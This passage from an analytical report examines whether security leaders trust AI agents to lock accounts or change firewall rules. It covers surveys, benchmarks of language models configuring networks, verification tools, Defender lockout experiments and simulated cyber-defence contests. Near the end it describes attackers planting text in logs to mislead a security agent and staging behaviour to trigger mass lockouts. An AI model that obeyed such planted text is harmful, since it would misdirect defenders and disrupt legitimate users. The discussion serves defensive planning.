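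Bansal's objection would apply even if the detector were perfect, because responding to a real attack can also cause harm. Suppose an attacker is using a firewall rule that also allows quarter-end accounting traffic. Removing the rule stops both. The break-even rule omits this harm because it counts only the harm from false alarms. Engineers could do some of the preparation in advance, such as listing which rules and accounts an agent may act on during an attack, but they would have to keep the list up to date.

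Splunk's *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?* describes a hypothetical company that changes its sign-in provider. An AI model with information only about the old provider raises a false alarm and blocks all authentication. Splunk, which sells security software, advises against automatically blocking addresses and domains without safeguards, although Arctic Wolf's respondents trusted that action most.

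More data would help with some of these cases. In Strike48's survey, 84% of leaders said their tools couldn't reach all their log data, and 65% had seen at least one investigation stall for that reason. Strike48 concludes that distrust of agents is partly a data problem, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its product searches scattered logs. The explanation is plausible for the 57% who fear incomplete data. But a log may not record that a payment run is due at seven, or that the finance manager is abroad. Some of the 49% of Arctic Wolf's respondents who cited a lack of human intuition may have been thinking of this kind of knowledge.

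**Unexplained reasoning.** Darktrace reports that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's freedom to act in their SOC until it can explain itself better, yet 89% say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. At least 63% must have given both answers, so they either want more than visibility or have other reasons for holding back. In Kai's survey, 52% of CISOs said that auditability and explainability would make them more confident about machine-led fixes. An explanation is most useful to an analyst who reads it before approving an action. Reading it afterwards can help correct the next lockout but can't prevent the one that has already happened. When Strike48 asked what would make leaders seriously evaluate a product within 90 days, the most common answer was proven results, including tests on their own data.

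Arctic Wolf lists concern about accountability among the causes of slow adoption, and 43% of the CISOs in Kai's survey named governance and compliance as an obstacle. Besides the question of who is legally responsible for a wrong lockout, it can be hard to find out who ordered it. Bansal points out that when one agent passes a request to another, the record of whose authority it carries can be lost. He wants logs to distinguish what a person did directly, what an agent did on a person's behalf, and what an agent did alone within preset limits. With an approval step, a named person has at least agreed to each action.

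**Excessive permissions.** The Fortune 500 CISO's company puts AI agents through the same purchasing review as other software, but looks harder at their permissions and the actions they can carry out. It also tests agents away from live systems where possible, including with prompt injection, the planted text Slankamenac warns about. Okta, which sells sign-in services, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half of the CISOs could confidently say where their agents are, what they can reach or what they may do. Bansal would give an agent only the authority its task requires, even when the person it works for has more.

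Arctic Wolf's respondents cited data privacy more often than any other concern, at 51%. Privacy is a reason to be careful about using AI at all, but a poor reason to require human approval for its actions. An agent investigating a finance manager's account reads her sign-in records and perhaps her mail before it recommends a lockout, so requiring approval for the lockout doesn't prevent that access.

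### Why the figures disagree

Several sponsors say that AI is more widely used than trusted, and they offer products to close that gap. Darktrace, for example, argues that waiting for human confirmation delays the response and overloads analysts. Sponsors can influence results by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. However, sponsorship is unlikely to explain the low trust, because the lowest figure comes from the university survey.

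That survey has not been peer reviewed, and its respondents were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn and professional associations, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Falowo and Bou Abdo calculated that about 140 responses would give a margin of error of five points, but they assumed that only 10% of people would give a particular answer. If opinion were evenly split, the same formula would require about 390 responses. With 194 randomly chosen respondents, the margin would be up to seven points, which still leaves the 13% well below half.

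Differences in wording probably matter more. "Remediation" can mean opening a ticket for an engineer, installing an update, isolating a laptop or disabling an account. Kai's CISOs were asked about vulnerabilities and Darktrace's respondents about a SOC, so 32% and 14% could both be accurate for the same companies. "AI" is just as ambiguous, and a leader who has used an intrusion prevention product for years may still say she doesn't trust AI to block an address.

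In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. The company suspects that leaders overestimate what their organisations have deployed.

Older data show a much wider gap. Exabeam (2025), a maker of security monitoring software, commissioned a survey of 1,000 professionals in early 2025. It found that 38% of executives but only 10% of analysts were willing to let AI complete tasks independently, according to Digitpatrox's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams*. Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* reports that 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts agreed that AI had significantly improved productivity. Analysts may be more cautious because they have to clear up after false alarms, and some may also fear for their jobs. AI products have changed a good deal since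 then, so the gap may have changed too.

In the SANS survey, half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. The sample included only 57 executives, so this difference is barely larger than chance could produce. But it is in the same direction as the other differences, so a survey that questions only CISOs, as Kai's did, may overstate how much AI does alone.

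The actions people trust AI to take can differ from the ones they allow. Arctic Wolf describes its 53% as respondents who trust AI with narrow actions, while Cybersecurity Dive says blocking addresses and domains was the only activity that most companies allowed AI agents to perform. A leader could trust an agent to block addresses but never have switched the feature on, and another could have bought a product without knowing that it blocks them by default. All these figures are people's accounts of their own organisations, and settings and action logs would be better evidence of practice.

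### Would most organisations let AI quarantine a network?

In a survey by Globalgig, a provider of managed networks, 68.8% of respondents said they would trust AI to quarantine a major part of their network automatically, which seems to contradict the other results. Such a quarantine would do far more damage than wrongly locking an account. Globalgig says it surveyed 490 IT and networking professionals, so the figure can't represent the views of CISOs.

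It also came with a condition. Respondents would trust the AI to act without human review if it detected a threat and its confidence passed a threshold, which Globalgig does not specify. Under the break-even rule, almost any action is worth taking above some level of certainty. If a wrong quarantine would do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay, the threshold is about 99.9%. One respondent may have had that figure in mind and another 80%, and both would have said yes. The 31% who did not say yes may doubt, reasonably, that a system reporting 99.9% confidence is right that often.

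The other answers are more cautious. In the same survey, 39.4% worried about AI making incorrect security decisions, and many of the written comments stressed human oversight, particularly for critical systems. Several respondents said it was too early to do without that oversight. Globalgig itself calls the 68.8% surprisingly high in *AI* (2026), a commentary on the results. It suggests that respondents are confident in their ability to govern AI, which they rated at 8.05 out of 10 on average. They also expected people to still run or assist with about 70% of their network operations in 2028.

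In a separate survey of 200 IT executives about AI in networking, 79% use AI agents but most still prefer to keep a person involved, according to TechTarget's *90% of IT leaders are seeing real ROI from AI networking* (2026). Globalgig's figure is best read as support for automatic action under conditions that nobody has yet specified.

### Questions about firewall rules and account lockout

None of these surveys reports results on editing, reordering or removing firewall rules, or on locking accounts. The closest question about firewalls is Arctic Wolf's, on blocking malicious addresses. A temporary block is the mildest change to a firewall, yet 47% of respondents did not say they trusted AI to block addresses, which Arctic Wolf attributes to fear of false positives. Nobody seems to have asked about removing a rule, but presumably fewer respondents would let AI do that.

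Cisco's *Firewalling in the AI Era* (2026) reports a research firm's survey of 500 professionals who knew their organisation's firewalls. Respondents put AI-assisted detection and response among their top three priorities for modernisation, but none of the published questions was about whether they would let AI change a firewall rule.

The closest survey question about accounts concerns giving users access rather than locking them out. Alger (2026), in *93% of Organizations Use or Plan to Use AI Agents*, reports that 93% of organisations use or plan to use AI agents for password resets, VPN access (remote connections to the company network) or other sensitive security tasks. The article names neither the sponsor nor the sample size. A password reset usually restores access for a user who forgot the password, so the main danger is that the agent lets in an impostor. An organisation could accept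 that risk and still refuse to let an agent lock accounts.

Falowo and Bou Abdo asked about autonomous containment, which includes account lockouts as well as much milder actions, but their question did not mention lockouts specifically. To find out what CISOs would allow, a researcher would have to name the action, the target and the circumstances, for example by asking whether an agent may disable a finance manager's account at 3 a.m. when the help desk is closed.

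## Tests of AI on firewall configuration

Researchers have also tested how well language models configure firewalls and other network equipment. Most of these experiments use simulated networks, and nearly all test whether a model can write a correct rule when told what the rule should achieve. There is much less evidence about how well models judge, during an attack, whether the network needs a new rule.

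### How a reasonable block can stop card payments

Suppose a shop's firewall applies the first rule that matches, and has three rules:

1. Allow the payment server to reach the card processor at 203.0.113.80.
2. Allow office computers to reach any website.
3. Block everything else.

An office computer starts sending data to 203.0.113.40, which belongs to a hosting company. The intruder could switch to a neighbouring address within minutes, so an AI agent proposes blocking all traffic to the company's range, 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. The proposal is reasonable given what the agent knows, but the card processor rents a server from the same hosting company. The result depends on where the agent puts the new rule.

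| Position of the new block | Card payments | Office traffic to the range |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | Stop | Stops |
| Between rules 1 and 2 | Continue | Stops |
| Between rules 2 and 3 | Continue | Continues |

The new rule does what the shop wants only in the middle position. But the default practice is to insert new rules at the top, according to *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers the access control lists that routers use to filter traffic.

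When firewall rules interfere with each other, researchers call it an anomaly, and they have names for the different kinds. At the top, the block shadows rule 1, because it comes earlier, has the opposite action and matches everything rule 1 would match. In the middle, which is the correct position, it creates two anomalies. It is a generalization of rule 1, meaning a broader rule with the opposite action that comes after a specific one, and it is correlated with rule 2, because the two partly overlap. At the bottom, it is redundant, because rule 3 would block the same traffic anyway. Lee, Lee and Chen note in *Enhancing Firewall Rule Anomaly Detection via LLM Alignment* that administrators often create anomalies on purpose, for example by adding an exception to a broad rule.

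Now suppose nobody ever wrote rule 1, and the payment server sits on the office network and has relied on rule 2 for years. The block stops payments in every position where it has any effect. A warning that it conflicts with rule 2 wouldn't help, because the block is meant to override rule 2. Somebody has to know that card payments depend on rule 2, and the engineer who set up the payments may have left.

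A university network operator told Ding and colleagues that staff there deploy new rules first and fix conflicts when users report them. This method finds rules that wrongly block traffic only after they cause an outage, and it will miss most rules that wrongly allow traffic. Alibaba, by contrast, has reported taking about a week to deploy one new policy in its cloud network. During an attack, there is no time for a week of checking or a second outage.

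### Finding conflicts between rules

Conventional software has detected anomalies for two decades. Firewall Policy Advisor compares rules two at a time, field by field. FIREMAN compares each rule with all the earlier ones together, which is faster but doesn't identify which earlier rule caused the anomaly.

In *Can AI Outsmart Firewall Errors?*, Lee and Chen tested whether four reasoning language models available in June 2025 could do the same job. Each model wrote 50 sets of 100 firewall rules and had to plant two examples of each type of anomaly in every set. A brute-force program then listed the anomalies actually present, and each model searched all 200 sets for them. OpenAI's o3 was best at planting anomalies and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding them, but no model did both well.

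The program supplied the correct answers, so a model could at best match it. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Even so, an agent that can run such a program would gain little by comparing the rules itself.

In the follow-up study, Lee and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to classify anomalies, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 99.4%. However, each question contained only two rules. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs, so a 0.6% error rate would produce about 30 wrong answers, while each model was asked to plant only eight anomalies in a set. The base-rate problem applies here too, because most pairs of rules in a real firewall don't conflict.

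They want models to correct anomalies eventually, because conventional programs can't always do so without changing what the administrator intended. That is a sensible division of labour, but a model can't determine the intention from two rules either. It would need a record of why each rule exists, and the shop has no such record for its payment server.

### Translating requests and repairing networks

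Moving a configuration from one vendor's firewall to another's is a relatively well-defined job, because the old configuration already specifies which traffic to allow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cross-Vendor Firewall Configuration Migration* (Zaman, 2026), a SANS Institute paper, compared Claude and ChatGPT on one such task. A case study can reveal the kinds of mistake a model makes, but one task is far too few to estimate an error rate, even if the configuration contains many rules, because errors within it are likely to be correlated.

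Plain-language requests leave more for the model to work out. Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn requests such as blocking ChatGPT in exam rooms into rules for simulated networks. Without human help, it interpreted 98.5% of requests correctly on a campus network with 41 routers, 90% on a cloud network with 171, and 36% on one with 1,026. The description of the largest network was too long for GPT-4o to process at once, and newer models may handle long descriptions better. After at most three rounds of corrections from network staff, GPT-4o interpreted every request correctly, though the staff had time to review its work and knew what each request meant.

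An agent can also correct itself if it sees the effects of its changes. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let agents read the settings of emulated routers, enter commands, run diagnostics and try again, for up to 20 turns. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. The best of eight set-ups, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning switched off, passed every test in 85.2% of 480 tasks. Its average score on the tests was 96.1%, which means many of the networks it got wrong still mostly worked. With reasoning switched on, it passed only 73.8% of tasks, partly because in 7.9% of runs it submitted its work without trying to change anything.

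The study covered only Qwen and DeepSeek models, and its tasks were mainly about routing, so 85.2% is neither the limit of current AI nor a success rate for firewall changes. The study also didn't penalize mistakes that an agent later corrected. An agent that cut off a server in the emulator and fixed the fault two turns later would still pass, but on a live firewall customers would have noticed the outage before the fix.

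*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task with less feedback. Its 231 scenarios each contain one to eight faults in a simulated network of 20 to 754 devices. Some of the faults are in access control lists. A model received the configuration files and a list of the requirements the network no longer met, and had to propose a repair without trying it out. GPT-5.2 did best, fixing everything without causing new faults in 25.5% of scenarios.

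Protogeros and colleagues also measured regressions, the requirements that a repair newly broke, as a share of all old and new violations. This share averaged 8.6% for GPT-5.2, the model that repaired the most. It averaged 3.5% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which succeeded completely almost as often as GPT-5.2, in 24.3% of scenarios. A CISO choosing between them for unsupervised work might reasonably prefer Claude.

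The low success rates may be due as much to the lack of feedback as to the size of the networks. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models on a simpler job, writing rules for intrusion detection systems, and found that feedback made a large difference. Only 22% of the rules from Llama-3.3 70B, the model with the best syntax, were valid at the first attempt. With a loop that returned errors for correction, large models reached success rates of up to 90%. However, writing a rule with valid syntax is much easier than writing a correct one.

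These test networks are also tidier than most companies' networks. Liu and colleagues adapted their tasks from manuals, tutorials and lab exercises, while *NetAgentBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, draws on the syllabus of a Cisco certificate. Protogeros and colleagues generated their configurations so that every feature had a purpose. A firewall with 15 years of accumulated exceptions would probably be harder for AI to handle, but none of these benchmarks measures how much harder.

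### A design that keeps the model away from the firewall

Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), two researchers at New York University, propose limiting what a model can get wrong. In *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, they describe a prototype that uses language models to interpret a request and ordinary software for everything else. One of their examples lets finance staff reach a supplier's invoices during working hours. The request goes through seven steps:

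1. The administrator types the request and supplies a file describing the network's addresses, services and zones (groups of machines that the firewall treats alike).
2. A language model matches the names in the request to entries in the file. "Finance" might become a range of addresses.
3. A language model then fills in a form with fields such as action, source, destination, port, zone and hours. Each field accepts only certain kinds of value, and the model can't write anything outside the form.
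4. Two programs look for faults such as an invalid port range. They issue warnings but don't stop the process.
5. A program called the Safety Gate rejects any rule that allows traffic from anywhere to anywhere, or that lacks a source, destination, zone or protocol. No other check can stop the process.
6. A compiler turns the form into commands for a Palo Alto Networks firewall. The same form always produces the same commands.
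7. Batfish, a program that simulates a network from its configuration files, checks that the commands are valid and refer only to things that exist. The administrator sees the results.

The prototype never connects to a firewall. In a company, engineers would review its commands and put them through the normal change approval process. In Help Net Security's *Turning plain language into firewall rules*, outside commentator Sehgal suggests that predefined controls such as rate limits could respond to an attack in the meantime without changing the underlying policy.

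A model that can only fill in a form can't invent a command or delete an existing rule, and a reviewer can read the form much faster than the commands. But the model can still put the wrong value in a field. If the file lists an old address for the invoice service, the rule will be valid but apply to the wrong machine.

The shop's block would pass every check because it has a source, a destination, a zone and a protocol, and its syntax is correct. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli describe no check that compares the new rule with those already on the firewall, so nothing would reveal that it shadows rule 1. The Safety Gate looks for rules that allow too much or leave something out, so by its description it would pass even a fully specified rule that blocks all traffic. A CISO who fears outages would want a second gate to catch rules that block too much.

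The evaluation covered much less than the design. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli wrote test cases for invented networks, such as an online shop and a factory, each with a request, the correct form and the correct commands. They report that about 85% of the cases passed but not how many cases there were, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Most failures came from ambiguous requests or from unusual features of the Palo Alto command language. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli left safety in real networks for later work, which they say would need long trials in shadow mode.

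The 85% may be too low, because a case passed only if the form and the commands matched the expected ones exactly, and there is often more than one correct way to configure a network. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best set-up scored 96.1% on behaviour but only 79.6% on similarity to the reference configuration.

### What verification can prove

Besides checking syntax, Batfish can calculate where a network would send traffic under a proposed configuration before anyone applies it. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli left this for future work, but Protogeros and colleagues used it to score every repair. Their requirements included reachability, which means traffic can get from one place to another, and isolation, which means it can't.

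For the shop, an engineer could write down two requirements:

- The payment server can reach 203.0.113.80.
- Office computers can't reach any address in the hosting company's range.

The top position fails the first requirement, the bottom position fails the second, and the middle position meets both. The software would find the right place for the block without judging attacks or payments, and its answer would cover all the traffic described in the requirements, while a test connection checks only that one connection. This is much stronger evidence that a rule is safe than a model's assurance, and it is also better than counting changed lines. The faults that Protogeros and colleagues introduced changed an average of 0.44% of a network's configuration lines but 6.8% of its requirements, and almost half of the requirements in the worst case.

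If nobody writes down the first requirement, the top position also passes verification. Verification proves that a configuration meets the stated requirements, but it can't prove that those requirements are complete or that they match what the business needs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests, which look for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. An agent can therefore pass every test even if it has broken a connection that the task didn't mention.

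One remedy is to derive the requirements from how the network behaves now and report every difference that a change would make. Protogeros and colleagues derived an average of 12,700 requirements from each of their healthy networks, and could treat them all as correct because they had built the networks themselves. In a company, current behaviour includes forgotten permissions and old mistakes. The comparison would report closing a dangerous opening as a loss, just as it would report stopping card payments, so someone would still have to decide which losses are acceptable.

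Ding and colleagues similarly built a system that finds conflicts between new and existing rules automatically but has an operator choose which rule takes precedence, because the choice depends on business considerations. They also argue that ordinary verification tools are poorly suited to finding these conflicts. Such a tool may stop at the first path where a rule fails, so the operator fixes one conflict and then discovers or creates another.

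The proof also depends on the simulation being accurate. Protogeros and colleagues warn that verification tools cover only some protocols and can model complicated behaviour wrongly. The proof applies only to the network as it was when the software read the files. If the card processor moves to a new address the next day, customers' card payments will fail even though the firewall still meets its written requirements.

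### Deciding that a rule is needed

In almost all of these experiments, a person or a test file supplied the goal. The network repair benchmark went a little further by requiring the model to diagnose a fault from its symptoms, but the model was told which connections were broken, and no attacker was trying to mislead it.

An agent acting alone can fail at making the decision or at writing the rule. Suppose it is right about an attack 99% of the time and writes a correct rule 85% of the time, roughly the best result in *NetConfArena*. If the errors are independent, it gets both right only 84% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold for the payment service account. The mildest action, a temporary block on a single address, is much easier to write than the *NetConfArena* tasks, so the decision matters most there. Both matter when the agent reorders or edits rules on the main firewall.

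*PACE*, by Samdaliri and Yao of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, presents the design that comes closest to making decisions during an attack. Software on a Linux machine watches for suspicious behaviour, such as a program making too many connections, and sends the details to a language model. The model proposes the smallest block that would stop the behaviour. A verifier then checks, among other things, that the block doesn't cut off an essential service, doesn't contradict existing rules and can be rolled back. If the block passes, the machine enforces it at once without human approval. If it fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again.

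The verifier depends on a list of essential services, which can be as incomplete as the shop's requirements. A small example in the paper shows how much depends on knowing which services are essential. One diagram shows the machine enforcing a block on port 22 of the address 10.0.0.1, but the text later gives the same block as an example of one the checks would reject.

Samdaliri and Yao also offer a proof that individually safe rules remain safe together, so the machine can add them quickly without rechecking the whole set. The proof assumes that the safety conditions combine in this way, but some don't. Suppose the card processor has a main address and a backup. Blocking either one is safe because the other still works, but blocking both stops all payments. An agent that adds many blocks during an attack should therefore verify the complete set each time.

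The researchers have built only a preliminary prototype, which simulates writing and checking the rules. They report that a high proportion of rules passed verification, but this doesn't measure how many of the blocks would have hit real attackers. They justify the system by pointing to false alarms from existing detectors, including one whose false-positive rate of 8.6% they consider too high for automatic enforcement. Verification doesn't lower that rate, because a harmless address that is wrongly flagged still gets blocked unless it's on the essential list.

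In the break-even rule, verification reduces C, the harm of acting on an innocent target, without changing p, the probability that the attack is real. If verification reliably prevents blocks on the payment service, the worst remaining mistake might cost $2,000 instead of $2 million. If waiting costs $200,000, the threshold for acting would then fall from 91% to about 1%.

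## Tests of automated containment under attack

Software can check that a new firewall rule won't block connections a business has listed as essential, but it can't determine whether an attacker wants the block. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper for the SANS Institute, Enriquez (2026) tested whether an attacker could deliberately trigger account lockouts.

### The test that disabled 18 accounts

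Enriquez had seen automatic containment confuse a security team during a real phishing incident. For the test, he built a small company network with 18 user accounts and protected it with Microsoft Defender XDR, a security suite that combines signals from devices, accounts and email. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains an attack without waiting for an analyst once Defender's confidence that the attack is real passes a threshold.

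He then imitated an intruder manually using several of the accounts. Defender's confidence passed the threshold and it disabled all 18 accounts, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). One belonged to the domain administrator, who controls the directory of users and machines, and the whole domain became inaccessible.

Enriquez's test ended with disabled accounts, but CSO Online links the danger to a new Defender function, which Microsoft was then previewing, that isolates devices by cutting them off from the network. A CISO who declines that function might still get the same result as Enriquez.

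Any one of the 18 lockouts might have been reasonable, but in combination they caused harm. A shop would have the same problem if its firewall blocked both the main and backup addresses of its card processor. Enriquez argues that automated containment systems "do not consistently account for system-level impact in their enforcement decisions".

He recommends, in general terms, governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and system-wide constraints. The third would have mattered most here. If Defender had been unable to disable the last working administrator account, it could still have locked the other 17, and somebody could have unlocked them.

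### Would it happen in a larger organisation?

The experiment shows that an attacker can use this product against its owner under some conditions, but it does not measure how often an attempt would succeed. All 18 lockouts came from one simulated attack, so they are closer to one observation than to 18. The test also covered only one product, and another vendor's might use different thresholds or milder actions.

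A large company is unlikely to lose every account to automated lockouts, because an intruder who works through a dozen accounts reaches most of an 18-person directory but almost none of a 50,000-person one. However, the company may have only ten people who can administer the directory, and an attacker could delay the response by getting just those ten locked out.

The result probably depends heavily on exclusions, the accounts and devices that an organisation tells Defender to leave alone. CSO Online's report on the test mentions no exclusions, and since Defender disabled every account, presumably none was excluded. A company that had excluded its emergency account would at least have kept a way in.

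Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave automatic attack disruption on, saying that opting out materially increases risk and that a few extra minutes can significantly affect the damage. It recommends tuning the level of automation for each group of devices and excluding selected users, devices or address ranges, and says customers can reverse automated actions at any time.

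This advice is sensible for an organisation with time to follow it. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that the feature matters most to organisations with under-resourced security teams, and that attackers can exploit it if nobody configures it. Those teams are probably also the least likely to have tuned it.

Exclusions also carry a risk. If a company excludes all its administrators, automatic lockout won't stop an intruder who takes over one of their accounts, which are the ones that can do the most damage. Excluding one or two emergency accounts is a better compromise, provided that nobody uses them for daily work and that any sign-in to them alerts someone immediately. The promise that customers can reverse any action also depends on having such an account, because somebody has to be able to sign in to reverse it.

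### AI agents working alongside Defender

A month after Enriquez's paper, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested AI agents on an eight-machine lab network that Defender was also protecting. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool used in the study. In each round, an agent chose protective policies to switch on, such as a rule against stealing stored passwords. NodeZero then attacked for an hour or two, and the agent received records of the attack before choosing again. One agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other used a small security model from Cisco.

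The agents never locked an account or responded to an attack in progress, so the study provides little evidence of how well they would do either. It is more useful as evidence on whether anyone could tell how well they performed. Defender's own automated response was running at its default setting, full automation, and was containing accounts without input from the agents. A total count of blocked actions therefore included both the agents' work and Defender's.

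Prinos and Brush traced each block to the policy or component responsible. Policies the agents chose produced 1.8% of the blocks in Claude's trials and 0.7% in the Cisco model's. Defender's own decisions produced the rest.

In one trial, the Cisco model's only decision was to leave a protection switched off, its default setting. Defender then blocked 926 actions by itself, and the share of recorded events that involved some form of prevention rose from 3.2% to 3.8%. In the paired trial, which began from the same baseline, Claude switched on three protections and the share fell to 2.2%. Ranking the agents by that share would put the Cisco model, which changed nothing, above Claude.

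Defender's behaviour also varied from day to day. Between two attacks on the lab two days apart, both with none of the agents' policies in force, its containment events rose from 111 to 991. Prinos and Brush describe this as the product's behaviour evolving, but their own procedure may have contributed. They had found in early trials that alerts left over from previous attacks raised the machines' risk scores and made Defender contain accounts sooner, yet they introduced a full clean-up between runs only after the second of their four pairs of trials. Either explanation is a problem for a CISO who wants to build a record of clean actions, because the system may behave differently from one month to the next.

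Defender was also far more selective than in Enriquez's test, where it locked out an administrator it perhaps should have spared. In the NodeZero test, it contained essentially one account, the first that NodeZero took over, and left alone the administrator accounts that NodeZero also used. Containing an account restricts what it can do on other machines, which is milder than disabling it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both studies are also too small to show which result is more typical.

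The researchers' software could release isolated machines automatically, but a person had to release each contained user in Defender's portal, which would take hours for several thousand accounts. Defender's records also had no matching block for two of the 15 attack steps that NodeZero recorded as stopped by the security software. The sample is small, but the mismatch is a reason to check a product's log against another source before using it to count errors.

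### How simulated contests charge for disruption

A simulator avoids some of these problems because researchers can repeat an attack on a network that doesn't change between runs. The most widely used simulations are the CAGE challenges, a series of contests from a military research partnership called the Technical Cooperation Program. A scripted attacker moves through a simulated network while the contestant's software defends it. Most contestants use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve its score.

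The scoring rules determine how much disruption a defender learns to tolerate. In the second challenge, a defender loses points every turn for each machine on which the attacker has privileged access, and loses more for more valuable machines, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025). "Restore" is the only defensive action with its own penalty. It returns a machine to a known clean state, which removes the attacker but interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

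The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, measures disruption more directly. It deducts points for work that simulated users lose, for services they can't reach and for damaging actions the attacker completes. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that it also deducts one point for every Restore a defender requests, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. This penalty made up 41% of all points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers usually compare their own with.

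The simulator penalizes some Restore requests that cause no disruption. If a defender requests a Restore while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the request but still deducts the point. The other standard defender, H-MARL Expert, has a check that holds back such requests. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check, the defender carried out exactly the same actions at every step, so no simulated user was worse off, but it lost 146 more points per run, roughly doubling its loss.

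The penalty for a Restore also affects how careful a defender needs to be. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its Restores were correct. That would be far too low for locking payment service accounts, where the break-even threshold in the earlier example was 91%. But if a needless Restore means losing one point and some work, while leaving an intruder in place means losing many more points, restoring on weak evidence can be the right choice. A defender trained with those penalties could be reckless in a company where a needless restoration stops payroll.

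Being right more often doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule that was right 65.2% of the time by the same criterion and recovered more machines than KEEP. When it sent requests without waiting for earlier actions to finish, it still scored 333 points less than KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalty for Restores.

Small differences between scores may be due to chance. Runs of the same defender, each averaged over the same 100 simulated attacks, differed by up to 14.9 points because the defender makes some choices at random. Fewer than five points separated first and second place on the contest's leaderboard.

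Researchers have used language models in these contests in two ways. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) had them choose defensive actions in CAGE 4 alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a shared score. *Ask the Expert* (2026) used a language model only during training, on the first two CAGE challenges. The model suggested responses for particular machines, and the agent being trained earned a bonus when it chose one of those responses. The bonus affects only what the agent learns, so the language model doesn't have to be available or trustworthy during a real attack.

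Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Army's cyber institute, write that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at fast choices, such as picking a containment action, but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. A language model's general knowledge might help with both problems, which is a reason to try both kinds of agent. The results of using language models on a real product are hard to interpret. In Prinos and Brush's study, the two models settled on the same three policies in six of eight trials, and Defender's own activity obscured the effect of those policies.

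That study also shows a limit of CAGE scores, since an agent that does well in a simulator may never have shared a network with a commercial product that contains accounts automatically. If the agent leaves a compromised account open for ten minutes to see where the intruder goes, and Defender locks it after two, the plan fails for a reason the agent could not have learned from the simulator.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that was trained to respond by reinforcement learning. For now, researchers can use CAGE results to compare designs, but a CISO can't use them to estimate how often account lockouts would be mistaken.

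### Planted text and staged behaviour

An attacker can mislead an agent that reads security data either by planting text for it to read or by behaving in a way that sets off its alarms.

The planted text Slankamenac warned about can reach a log through a username typed into a sign-in page, a file name or an email subject line. A language model receives this text along with its instructions and may not tell the two apart. An attacker could write that the suspicious activity is an authorised test, or that the real culprit is an administrator. An analyst who approves actions based on the agent's summary may repeat its mistake, so approval protects best when the analyst also sees the underlying records.

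Attackers who stage behaviour don't need false text, and Enriquez's test measured one such attack. The records that reached Defender were accurate because someone was doing what they described, so filtering out suspicious wording would not have prevented any of the 18 lockouts. An agent might do better if it also considered who would benefit from the response, but a CISO shouldn't rely on that when she can prevent the agent from disabling every administrator.

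Removing language models from the decision would protect against planted text but not against staged behaviour. A playbook that disables any account with a given pattern of sign-ins is even easier to trigger, since anyone who knows the pattern can reproduce it. An attacker needs to know less about the target's systems if many companies use the same product with the same default settings.

### Why past precision doesn't carry over to an attacker who wants the lockout

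If a product's automated containment has 99% precision on ordinary attacks, that figure is very weak evidence of how precise it will be against an attacker who is trying to trigger it.

One reason is how reviewers score lockouts. If the intruder in a case like Enriquez's really was using the accounts, a reviewer would mark all 18 lockouts as correct, and the product would score 100% on an attack that shut down the domain. If he had only made innocent accounts look compromised, the lockouts would count as errors, but 18 more errors among 100,000 actions would lower precision only from 99% to 98.98%.

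The way vendors collect the evidence is another reason. According to Microsoft, Defender's detectors run for a period in audit mode before broad release, recording what they would have done. This is a good way to find out how often travelling employees and new software cause false alarms. But a detector in audit mode can't lock anyone out, so nobody has a reason to trick it into doing so until it is allowed to act.

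Precision is also an average over the attackers a system has faced. Rice and colleagues tested a different attacker by keeping the actions available to CAGE 4's scripted intruder but making it quicker to take full control of machines, more likely to return to machines it already held, and more focused on causing damage. With the defenders and network unchanged, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843. These scores measure total losses, so they don't show how much precision changed. But if past results don't predict losses against a more aggressive script, they are unlikely to predict losses against a person who has studied the product.

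The break-even rule can include such a person. Call an alarm staged if the attacker's aim is the lockout itself, and let s be the share of alarms that are staged. For the rest, let G be the average saving from acting at once, which is pL − (1 − p)C. For a staged alarm, let D be the damage that the lockout does, and assume that waiting for approval would avoid it. Acting at once is then cheaper on average when (1 − s)G > sD, which rearranges to:

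s < G/(G + D)

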